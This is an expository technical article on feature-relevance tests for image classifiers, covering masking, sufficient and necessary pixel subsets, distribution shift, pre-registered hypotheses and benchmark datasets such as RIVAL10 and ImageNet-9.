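# Testing whether image classifiers rely on a given part of the image

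## What a feature test can ask of a neural network

A feature-relevance test is an experiment on an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to classes such as "tennis ball" or "melanoma". The tester picks a part of the image that may matter, such as an animal's face or the ruler next to a mole. The tester then removes either that part or everything else from many images and measures how the predictions change. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training fits these weights to labelled examples. Nobody specifies which parts of the image the network should use, and it is hard to work out from the weights which parts it does use.

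### Pixels, masks and risk

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers per image. Here, X denotes this list and Y denotes the correct label. A classifier f turns X into a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability.

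A subset S is any set of pixel positions, and its complement is all the other positions. A region is a connected subset, such as a rectangle or the outline of a dog. The hypothesised feature is the subset the tester proposes, before the test, as one that matters.

The tester overwrites pixels rather than removing them, because the network needs a full list of numbers as input. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, write Z for the masked image, which equals X at every position outside S and a constant M at every position inside it. Other testers fill those positions with a blur, noise or generated content instead.

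A loss function ℓ scores one prediction against the true label, with higher numbers for worse predictions. The simplest gives 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Cross-entropy, the usual choice in training, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01. Risk is the expected loss over all the images that the source of the data could produce:

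R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The tester estimates the risk by averaging the loss over images held out of training. Under the simple loss, the risk is the error rate. The risk of the same function on masked images is R_S(f) = E[ℓ(f(Z), Y)].

### Reliance and predictive relevance

"Does S matter?" can mean two things. It can mean: does this trained network use S? Call that reliance, and measure it by R_S(f) − R(f), the extra loss that one fixed network suffers when the tester masks S. Or it can mean: does S help anyone predict the label who already has the rest of the image? That is predictive relevance. Dai and colleagues define it by comparing two ideal predictors, the best possible function f⋆ on whole images and the best possible function g⋆ on masked ones. With the sign turned so that more relevance gives a larger number, it is

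R_S(g⋆) − R(f⋆)

This gap is never negative, because a predictor that sees the whole image can always ignore S. Under cross-entropy, it is zero exactly when the pixels in S add no information about the label beyond what the rest of the image provides. Under the simple loss, a gap of zero means only that S cannot improve accuracy. The formula doesn't involve a trained network, so predictive relevance is a property of the data.

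Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give a standard measure for the first question. Their "model reliance" is a fixed model's loss when each example's value of the variable is replaced with that of another, randomly drawn example, divided by the model's ordinary loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the loss. They also stress that many models may predict almost equally well while relying on different variables, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. One model's reliance is therefore a poor guide to another's.

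In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. They kept only 5% of the pixels in each test image, using a search procedure to choose pixels that suited one network. That network classified the reduced images with 94.8% accuracy. A second network of the same design, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached 25.8%. Some loss was to be expected because the pixels were chosen for the first network, but a drop this large means the two networks relied on largely different evidence.

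Confusing the two questions causes practical problems, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index scored zero under a method of dividing credit that breaks the correlations between inputs, but it got some credit under a method that preserves them, even though the model never received it. Chen and colleagues consider each answer right for some purpose. A person refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model used, whereas a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the data and would be misled by a model that happened to pick one gene out of a correlated group.

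*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a skin-cancer network trained on pictures in which a microscope artefact was associated with melanoma. The network was then audited on pictures in which a timestamp often appeared with the artefact, although no training image had contained a timestamp. The method's importance score for the timestamp stayed near zero, which is correct because the network had never learned to use timestamps.

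### Keeping a subset and removing it

Reliance itself comes in two forms. A subset is sufficient if the network's prediction survives when the tester keeps that subset and masks everything else. It is necessary if the prediction changes when the tester masks that subset and keeps everything else. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, state both definitions for a single image and add that the subset must be minimal, with no pixels to spare. (Writing a hypothesised feature formally is the business of the next section.)

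Their results show how much the two can differ. Across three networks, the sufficient subsets their search tool found covered about 4% of the image on average. In one photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient subset preserved the prediction, but confidence fell from 0.6 for the whole image to 0.04. For a colobus monkey, masking a patch around the muzzle changed the prediction to "guenon", another monkey, so those pixels were necessary for predicting the species but not for predicting a monkey.

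A sufficient subset can stop being sufficient when slightly more of the true image is added. In a ladybug photograph, Kelly and Chockler found a subset that yielded "ladybug", but restoring at most 20 more pixels changed the answer to "eft", a young newt. The whole photograph yielded "ladybug" again.

### Two regions and two networks

A small example shows how all these ideas differ. Every image contains two squares, A and B. Both are white in class 1 and black in class 0, and the classes are equally common. White has the value +1, black has the value −1, and the replacement value is grey, 0.

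The first network uses only A, and outputs class 1 if A is above 0 and class 0 otherwise. The second adds the two values and outputs class 1 if the sum is above 0, so it can classify an image from either square alone. The table gives the accuracy of each network, first with fixed weights (an inference-time test) and then after training from scratch on images with A masked (a retraining test).

| Network | Nothing masked | A masked | B masked | Both masked | Retrained with A masked |
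|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only A | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Uses either square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

When A is masked, the first network outputs class 0 for every image and is right half the time. By the measure above, its reliance on A is 0.5, the highest possible without doing worse than chance. But A has no predictive relevance, because the best predictor on whole images makes no errors, and neither does the best predictor without A, which uses B. Retraining produces that predictor and returns accuracy to 100%. A tester who reported only the last column would correctly conclude that the data can be classified without A, but would miss that the first network relies on it.

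By symmetry, B has no predictive relevance given A either, but the two squares together have a predictive relevance of 0.5, because with both removed no classifier can do better than guessing. A tester therefore cannot add up results for separate subsets. The two measures can also differ when neither is zero. Suppose B matched the label in only 90% of images. The first network's accuracy would still fall from 100% to 50% when A was greyed out, but a network retrained without A would reach 90%, so the predictive relevance of A would be 0.1.

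The second network is harder to test because, for a class 1 image, either square is sufficient and neither is necessary. Masking A or B alone has no effect, so a test that removes one region at a time finds no reliance anywhere, even though the network depends entirely on the two squares. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates the same failure with a tiny network whose output has saturated. When its two inputs are both 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The tester can avoid this failure by masking both squares at once, or by keeping one and masking the other.

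If the second network's threshold is raised from 0 to 1, it still scores 100% on whole images. But with A grey, the sum for a class 1 image is exactly 1, which is not above the threshold, so the prediction flips. Each square is now necessary, and neither is sufficient. Accuracy on whole images doesn't reveal this change, and neither do tests on class 0 images, because all these networks output class 0 for a fully grey picture. For class 0 images, every subset therefore passes as sufficient, even the empty one, and none is necessary. This is one reason to test across a whole dataset.

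Real networks often resemble the second one. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) cut each of 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence. ResNet50 is a widely used convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image. For it, they found an average of 6.8 such sets per image, with about seven patches in each. They call such networks "disjunctive" because the sets act like alternatives joined by a logical OR. Several transformers, a newer design, built their decisions more gradually from many parts of the image, and their confidence also fell gradually as parts were removed.

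Those sets overlap, so 6.8 is too high a count of the separate ways to reach an answer. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), an earlier study of convolutional networks, found about two sufficient sets per image when the sets could not share any patches, and about five when two sets could share one patch. Squares A and B are an example of two sets with no patch in common.

### Distribution shift

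The training data in the example contained no images with a grey square. This difference between the training images and the masked test images is called distribution shift, and it makes every inference-time result harder to interpret. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that if two inputs are always equal in the data, changing just one of them produces an input that never occurs in the data.

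A third, hypothetical network uses only B, except that it outputs class 0 whenever A is grey. It never uses A on real images. Masking A with grey still lowers its accuracy to 50%, the same as for the network that uses only A, but here the test has detected a reaction to grey.

If square A is swapped in from another image, as Fisher and colleagues do with their variables, this third network stays at 100% accuracy, so the test finds no reliance on A. The second network, which kept 100% accuracy when A was grey, falls to 75%, because half the time the borrowed A contradicts B and the sum is 0. A more cautious replacement draws A only from values that fit the rest of the image. Then a white B always brings a white A, nothing changes, and even the network that reads only A loses no accuracy. The test now addresses the data question instead of the network's reliance on A. According to *A Guide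 to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), a non-zero score from this kind of replacement implies that the feature adds information about the label beyond the other features, but a score of zero does not in general imply that it adds none.

Retraining on masked images removes the shift between training and test images, because the new network trains and runs on the same kind of masked image. However, the result then applies to the new network rather than the one being tested.

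### From occlusion to removal tests

Both kinds of test are older than deep learning. In 2001, Leo Breiman measured a variable's importance in random forests (collections of decision trees) by shuffling its values and recording how much accuracy fell. In the same year, Lipovetsky and Conklin used the other kind of test, fitting a separate model for each subset of variables.

Zeiler and Fergus brought the idea to large image networks in 2013. To find out whether their network located the object or just used its surroundings, they slid a grey square across the picture and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position. For a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest detector in the network's fifth layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork,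 but the final output was most sensitive to the wheel. The region that activates part of a network therefore may not be the region its output depends on. However, these maps covered only three pictures, and a single moving square tests one region at a time, so it has the blind spot described above. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) records a variant from 2014 that used patches of random pixels instead of grey.

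Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 explanation methods that work by removing inputs. They showed that three choices specify each method: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results. They trace the reasoning behind these methods to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one.

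Accuracy figures, even when broken down by group, do not compare a network's output on the same image with and without a feature. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had examined. The network's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one, was 0.940 on X-rays that showed a chest drain and 0.770 on those without. Drains treat collapsed lungs, so a network that finds drains is useless for undiagnosed patients. The gap makes reliance on the drain plausible, but patients with drains may differ in other ways. Masking the drain in the same X-ray would hold those differences fixed.

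The most extreme removal test masks the entire image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading AI models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the questions from six visual benchmarks without the pictures. The models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. A small text-only model trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark beat all the leading models on held-out questions, and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model used the picture. They don't show that it ignored the picture either, because the text, like square B in the second network, may be sufficient by itself even if the model uses the image whenever it has one.

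## Writing a hypothesised feature as a set of pixels

A tester may suspect that a network recognises a 9 by its loop, or a dog by its head. To test this, the tester must specify which pixels make up the loop or the head in every image of the dataset. There are several ways to do this, and they can select different pixels in the same image.

### Fixed regions and object masks

The simplest way to write a hypothesised feature as a set of pixels is to use the same coordinates for every image. Dai and colleagues did this to test which parts of an image help to tell a 7 from a 9 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. One hypothesised feature was the rectangle in rows 7 to 16 and columns 9 to 16, where part of the 9's loop usually falls. They found strong evidence that this rectangle helps prediction, and none for two rectangles lower down, where the digits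 look alike.

A fixed region makes sense only if the same coordinates show the same thing in every image. MNIST digits meet this condition fairly well because they are centred and similar in size. For chest X-rays, Dai and colleagues first cropped each image to the lungs, then used one rectangle per lung. For a dataset of pre-aligned faces, they located the eyes, nose and mouth with landmark-detection software and plotted the positions to check that each rectangle covered its part in most faces.

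Photographs of dogs have no such alignment, so the tester needs a separate region S(x) for each image x. This is usually a binary mask, which has a 1 for every pixel in the region and a 0 for every other pixel. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) uses such masks for features that mean something to specialists, such as the organs in pictures of gall-bladder surgery. Expert outlines are expensive, and the surgical dataset has only 1,015 images. In some fields an algorithm can replace the annotator. For example, cosmologists search maps of matter in the universe for voids, which are less dense than average, and clusters, which are denser, and a standard segmentation algorithm can outline both.

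A segmentation program can also outline dogs' heads, but the tester should compare some of its masks with hand-drawn ones. Jin and colleagues score the match by dividing the number of pixels that appear in both masks by the number that appear in at least one. If the program and the annotator each mark 100 pixels and 80 of these appear in both masks, the score is 80/120, or 0.67. Hiding only the pixels the program marked would leave a fifth of the head visible, which may be enough for the network to recognise the dog.

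### Partial images

Coordinates and masks say where a feature is but not what it looks like. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, put both into the definition. They write an image as a set of pairs, each made up of a position and the value found there:

x = {(1, x₁), (2, x₂), …, (d, x_d)}

A feature z is a partial image, which is a smaller set of such pairs. An image x contains z when z ⊆ x, meaning that x matches z's value at every position in z. The tester can allow any set of pairs, only connected sets, or only sets of a certain size.

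The three images below show how the definitions differ when an object moves. White is 1 and black is 0. Images 1 and 2 show a short bar in different places, and image 3 shows a long bar.

```
Image 1      Image 2      Image 3
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
1 1 0 0      0 1 1 0      1 1 1 1
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
```

Suppose a classifier outputs "bar" whenever at least one pixel is white. A tester hypothesises that it relies on the short bar in image 1, and uses black as the replacement value.

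| Definition of the feature | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Predictions that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed region: row 2, columns 1 and 2 | Whole bar masked | Half the bar masked | Half the bar masked | 1 of 3 |
| Image-specific region: the short bar | Whole bar masked | Whole bar masked | No short bar to mask | 2 of 2 |
| Partial image: white at row 2, columns 1 and 2 | Contained, whole bar masked | Not contained | Contained, half the bar masked | 1 of 2 |

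The fixed region measures how much the classifier relies on one part of the frame, regardless of what it contains, while the object mask measures how much it relies on short bars anywhere in the image. The partial image specifies one pattern in one place, so it misses the bar that moved and includes a long bar that happens to match the pattern.

Exact matching is also strict for photographs. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, two photographs seldom match on more than a few pixels outside areas of pure black or white. But a partial image is precisely defined, so a tester can count how often the images that contain it belong to a given class. This count is the starting point for measuring how informative a chosen feature is.

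### Sufficient reasons

Whether a subset is sufficient depends on what the tester puts in the other positions. Logicians remove this dependence by requiring the prediction to survive every possible content. Write c(x) for the class that the network predicts. In this strict sense, S is sufficient for the prediction on x if

c(x′) = c(x) for every image x′ that agrees with x on S.

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation or a prime implicant, is a subset that meets this condition but would stop meeting it if any one of its pixels were dropped. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, point out that any larger subset that contains it also meets the condition, because fixing more pixels leaves fewer images x′ for the guarantee to cover. When the remaining pixels are instead filled with a single replacement value,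 adding true pixels can change the classification, as it did when restoring a few more pixels changed the ladybug's label to newt.

The strict definition gives different results for the two-square network that adds the values of A and B. In a class 1 image, either white square was sufficient when the other was grey. Now the other square can take any value, including black, which would bring the sum to 0 and flip the prediction, so the only sufficient reason contains both squares. In a class 0 image, a black A keeps the sum at or below 0 whatever B is, and the same holds for a black B, so each square is a sufficient reason alone. The empty subset passed the grey test for every class 0 image but fails here, because both squares could be white.

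"Every possible content" includes pure noise, which no camera would produce. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort the alternatives by what may fill the remaining positions:

- A baseline sufficient reason preserves the prediction for one fixed filling, such as grey.
- A probabilistic one preserves it with probability at least 1 − δ when the filling comes from a stated distribution.
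- A robust one preserves it for every filling within a stated distance ε of the original pixels.

Kelly and Chockler add a practical compromise that requires the subset to preserve the prediction against each of several chosen backgrounds. One background can be another photograph, with the subset pasted on top.

One prediction can have many sufficient reasons. Huang and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one of them, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. These definitions describe one network's prediction on one image, so logical relevance differs from predictive relevance, which concerns the data.

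### A classifier with four inputs

Huang and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a classifier that has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, if x₁ and x₄ are both 1, or if x₃ and x₄ are both 1. Otherwise it outputs 0, as it does for the input (0, 1, 0, 0).

To guarantee this output, a subset must block all three combinations. Fixing x₁ at 0 blocks the two that involve x₁, and fixing either x₃ or x₄ at 0 blocks the third. The sufficient reasons are therefore {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Every sufficient reason must include x₁ because x₂ is already 1, so changing x₁ to 1 would change the output even with all the other inputs fixed.

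| Input | Value | Sufficient reasons that include it | Output if it alone changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | {1, 3} and {1, 4} | 1 | Necessary |
| x₂ | 1 | None | 0 | Irrelevant |
| x₃ | 0 | {1, 3} | 0 | Relevant, not necessary |
| x₄ | 0 | {1, 4} | 0 | Relevant, not necessary |

Replacing inputs with 0 at inference time would reveal none of this, because three of the inputs are already 0 and setting x₂ to 0 does not change the output. Masking the black background of a digit with black has the same problem.

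In another of their examples, the classifier outputs 1 if at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, and it ignores x₄. When all four inputs are 1, any two of the first three form a sufficient reason, so all three are relevant but none is necessary.

A feature can be irrelevant for one input and relevant for another. In the first classifier, x₂ is irrelevant for (0, 1, 0, 0), but for (1, 1, 0, 0) changing x₂ alone turns the output from 1 to 0. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, call a feature useful if changing it alone changes the output for at least one input. They prove that a feature is useful exactly when it is necessary for some input, and exactly when it is relevant for some input.

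For image networks this is a very weak property. A corner pixel that is black in every MNIST digit may still change the network's prediction on some image of random noise. The pixel would then count as useful, even though it has no predictive relevance and the network's accuracy on digits does not depend on it.

### How hard it is to find sufficient reasons

A program can find one sufficient reason by starting with all the pixels fixed and freeing them one at a time, except those that could change the prediction if freed. The result depends on the order in which the program tries the pixels, and it may be much larger than the smallest sufficient reason. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) gives an example in which each of two inputs is enough on its own to explain the same prediction. Its method searches for the smallest explanation by repeatedly testing the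 smallest candidate that earlier failures have not ruled out.

Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest subset with a fixed baseline is NP-complete in networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. No known method for NP-complete problems stays fast as the input grows. They also proved that the robust version is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which is widely believed to be harder still, and that the probabilistic version is harder than NP-complete under standard assumptions. With n pixels and a fixed baseline, even finding a subset guaranteed to be within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size is NP-hard for any ε above zero. These are worst-case results, and Bassan and colleagues note that they do not directly limit how fast a heuristic search runs in practice.

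Logical relevance is also hard to decide, because a program may have to search many candidate subsets. For neural networks, Huang and colleagues showed that the problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, but they did not show that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

Necessity is much easier to check. Capdevielle and Cifuentes proved that a feature is necessary for a prediction exactly when changing that feature alone can change the prediction. If all the other features together are sufficient, some sufficient reason leaves this feature out. If they are not, every sufficient reason must include it. A program therefore only needs to run the network once for each value the feature can take, which works for any network that runs quickly.

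A grey pixel has 256 possible values, so testing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit takes about 200,000 runs. This is feasible, but the number of runs grows with the number of possible values. A colour pixel has about 16.8 million, and a region of only ten grey pixels, treated as one feature, has 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴. The theorem therefore gives a practical way to find necessary pixels but not necessary regions, and it gives no algorithm for features with a continuous range of values. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call the theorem "bittersweet" because few features are likely to meet such a strong condition.

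The best guarantees for image networks still cover only small changes. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) searched for robust sufficient reasons on MNIST while letting the free pixels vary by at most 0.05, a twentieth of the range from black to white on the usual scale. They averaged their results over images for which changes of that size could flip the prediction. The minimal subsets contained about 114 of the 784 pixels for a small convolutional network, taking 34 seconds per image to find, and about 224 for a fully connected network. Allowing larger changes cannot shrink the smallest sufficient subset. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper design, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. To test whole objects in large photographs, a tester has to use chosen replacement values and statistics over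 many images.

### Pixels, patches and objects

The tester also has to choose the size of the unit used to build the set. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, so there are 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible subsets of single pixels. Dividing the image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels reduces this to 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion. Allowing only one square of that size, in any position, leaves 37,249. Patches are convenient for a search, but their edges cut through objects. Object masks follow the outlines of objects but need annotation. Single pixels need no annotation, but Jin and colleagues consider them too fine to have a clear meaning for a person.

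Single pixels also make poor hypotheses because each one may have almost no effect. Suppose a network outputs class 1 when the average of 100 pixels is above 0.5, and all of them are 1. Setting any one pixel to 0 lowers the average to 0.99, which doesn't change the prediction. The prediction changes only when at least 50 pixels are set to 0. Testing one pixel at a time would therefore miss all 100, just as masking one square at a time missed A and B.

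Boumazouza and colleagues make the same point about proofs, warning that two features may be "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical". In the four-input example, changing x₃ or x₄ alone leaves the output at 0, but changing both turns it to 1. So a program that can free each pixel in a batch separately cannot necessarily free them all together.

Larger parts can behave in the same way. In their study of facial expressions, Dai and colleagues tested each eye alone and then both together. In one version of their test, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the region adds nothing to prediction) was 0.16 for the left eye, 0.36 for the right and 0.006 for both. They suggest that each eye carries much of the information in the other, as squares A and B did.

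A larger region is easier to detect but locates the information less precisely. If a dog's head has predictive relevance, so does the whole dog, because masking more pixels can never help the best possible predictor. But the whole dog can be relevant when the head is not, since the information may be in the legs. Dai and colleagues tested the effect of size on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes. They used Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the areas that matter most to a network's prediction, and took the top-ranked pixels of each image as the hypothesised feature. The p-value was 0.31 with the top 5% of pixels, 0.006 with the top 10%, and about 4 in 100 million with the top 30%. The lack of evidence at 5% may mean only that the remaining pixels supplied the same information as the masked ones.

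Even if masking a dog's head changes a network's prediction, masking the whole dog may not, because masking more of the image can bring back the original prediction. A tester who finds that the network relies on the head therefore still has to test the whole dog separately.

### Fixing the hypothesis before the test

With so many possible subsets, some will seem to matter by chance. Suppose a tester tries 20 regions that do not matter, each with a 5% chance of passing as relevant. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A tester who reports only a region that passed has made a Type I error, declaring a subset relevant when it is not. A tester can make the same error by moving the edges of a rectangle until an effect appears, or by deciding after seeing the results whether the ears belong to the head.

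Testers can use one set of images to choose a region and another to test it. Choosing the region from a saliency map of the same image being tested calls for a statistical correction. In Dai and colleagues' procedure, the tester specifies the region at the start, then divides the data into one part for training the networks and another for comparing their losses. For the CIFAR-100 experiment, they drew the heatmaps with one network, AlexNet, and ran the tests on the separate test set with another, ResNet50.

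The tester has to specify in advance the coordinates of a fixed region or, for an image-specific region, the rule that produces the mask, including the segmentation program or the annotators' instructions. The masks can be made later, provided that the annotators do not see the network's predictions, which might influence where they draw the line. A partial image should come from a training image rather than a test image, because the image it was cut from automatically contains it.

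### Features that are not sets of pixels

Some hypotheses, such as that a network relies on colour, texture or fine detail, do not fit any of these definitions. No set of pixels can separate a dog's colour from its shape, because every pixel of the dog contributes to both.

In such cases, a transformation T of the whole image replaces the subset. Reliance is then the extra loss on transformed images, R(f ∘ T) − R(f), where f ∘ T means transforming the image and then running the network. Masking is the special case in which T overwrites the pixels in S. Wäldchen and colleagues likewise use subsets for convenience and note that their theory extends to more abstract features.

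The tester can remove colour by replacing the three colour values at each pixel with their average. Fine detail corresponds to high spatial frequencies, which are rapid changes of brightness across the image. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, and the tester can remove fine detail by setting the coefficients of the high-frequency waves to zero. This removes a subset of waves rather than a subset of pixels, and removing even one wave changes pixels all over the image. Texture has no comparably simple list of numbers to delete. The tester can cut the image into patches and shuffle them, which keeps local texture but breaks up the overall shape. There are also more elaborate transformations for setting shape against texture.

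The distinction between the network and the data also applies to transformations of the image. Turning a photograph into its negative loses no information, so the best possible predictor does equally well on negatives, and what the transformation changes has zero predictive relevance. A network trained only on ordinary photographs may still fail badly on negatives.

Transformations also remove more than the feature they target. Converting an image to grey erases the border between a red area and a green area of equal brightness, so some shape is lost along with the colour. Blurring a picture of a cat removes the whiskers as well as the texture of the fur.

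## Choosing the image dataset

After defining a feature, the tester chooses which images to test it on. In ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels matter. Some datasets add outlines of objects and their parts, so the tester knows where a feature is but not whether a network uses it. In other datasets, the experimenter has planted the feature and therefore knows how it relates to the label. This gives the experimenter more control, but the images look less like the ones a network will process in use.

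### Standard benchmarks

MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits, 10,000 of them for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs for training and 50,000 for validation. UTKFace has more than 20,000 photographs of faces, with labels for age, sex and ethnicity.

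MNIST and the cropped and aligned version of UTKFace suit tests of whether a given rectangle helps prediction, because the rectangle covers roughly the same part of the digit or face in every image. The objects in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs are not aligned, so the tester needs a mask for each image. CIFAR-10 has no masks, and ImageNet has only rectangles around the objects in some of its photographs.

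None of these benchmarks specifies which parts of an image a network relies on, so a tester can't check a result against them. If masking every dog's ears doesn't change accuracy, the network may not use ears, or the test may have missed that it does. Common sense is a poor guide to what a network uses, since networks can classify many CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs from a small fraction of the pixels. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, add that the misleading correlations a tester most wants to find in natural data are, by definition, unknown.

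### Masks for objects and attributes

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs with much more detailed labels. The photographs come from 20 ImageNet classes, paired to match the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Paid workers marked which of 18 attributes each photograph shows, such as wings, wheels, horns or floppy ears, and then outlined each attribute and the whole object. A tester can therefore mask the ears of every dog without drawing any outlines. The workers' outlines are only approximate. On control images with known answers, they scored 0.745 on average on the overlap measure that Jin and colleagues use.

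The attributes carry most of the information about the class. A linear classifier given only the list of attributes reached 93.3% accuracy. This result is about the data, though, and a network may still recognise trucks without using their wheels.

Moayeri and colleagues used the object masks to compare how sensitive networks are to the object and to the background. Instead of overwriting pixels, they added random noise to one or the other, at seven strengths and ten times per strength for each of about 5,000 test images. Let a_o be the accuracy with noise on the object, a_b the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two. Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, is

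RFS = (a_b − a_o) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so the measure runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. A network that scores 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background has an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. One that scores 85% and 95% has an RFS of 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, although the gap is half as wide.

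On average, the networks of the time were more sensitive to the object than to the background. Among the ResNets, those with the lowest RFS had been trained adversarially, on images altered to fool the network. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues, because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easily fooled. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions, also had a lower RFS than networks trained on class labels. For ships and birds, noise in the background often lowered accuracy more than noise on the object.

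Noise of equal strength per pixel adds up to more in a larger region, which could distort these results, but Moayeri and colleagues found similar ones after equalising the total. They also acknowledge that RIVAL10's test images overlap with ImageNet, on which most of the networks had trained, so the accuracies are not reliable estimates of accuracy on new photographs.

*Saliency-R1* (2026) applies a similar noise test to a vision-language model, which answers in text. The model's training included a reward based on heatmaps of the image areas behind its answers. After this training, noise on the foreground lowered accuracy more than before, and noise on the background lowered it less. The images came from the project's own test set, so the result is not directly comparable with those on RIVAL10.

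### Swapped backgrounds

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9 to test classifiers on images with misleading backgrounds, which adding noise does not produce. The dataset groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, with 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. An algorithm cuts out each object. The Mixed-Same version pastes the object onto a background from another image of the same class, and Mixed-Rand uses a background from a randomly chosen class. The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

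The table shows their results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on ImageNet photographs from the nine classes.

| Training data | Original photographs | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 17.8% |
| Nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points | 43.6% |

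The two networks have the same design and almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but by this measure the second depends on the background more than twice as much. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training images explained the difference, and neither explained all of it.

The table also shows why the comparison needs Mixed-Same. The first network loses 13.9 points even when the new background comes from the right class, partly because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges. A tester who compared Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would attribute a loss of 19.9 points to the background instead of 6.0. Xiao and colleagues estimate that about 35% of images need their background. They counted images that a network classified correctly in the original but not in the Mixed-Rand version. They did not use Mixed-Same as a control for this count, so it probably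 includes some failures caused by the pasting.

Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40–50% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. The backgrounds therefore contain information about the class, but this doesn't establish predictive relevance, because the object may already supply the same information. Some of the accuracy also came from the shape of the hole left by removing the object. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on the background-only images, apparently because the size of the missing rectangle gave a clue to the class.

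Sehwag, Oak and colleagues ran a related test in *Time for a Background Check!* (2020), painting the object white and testing 32 ImageNet networks. Guessing among the thousand classes would give 0.1% accuracy, while ResNet-18 reached 0.89% and the most accurate network in their main comparison reached 5.88%. They warn that the rectangles marking the objects are unreliable because, in a picture of several ants, for example, some ants may lie outside them and stay visible. Both groups found that more accurate networks classified more images correctly from the background alone, but also coped better with a changed background, so the original background was necessary for fewer images.

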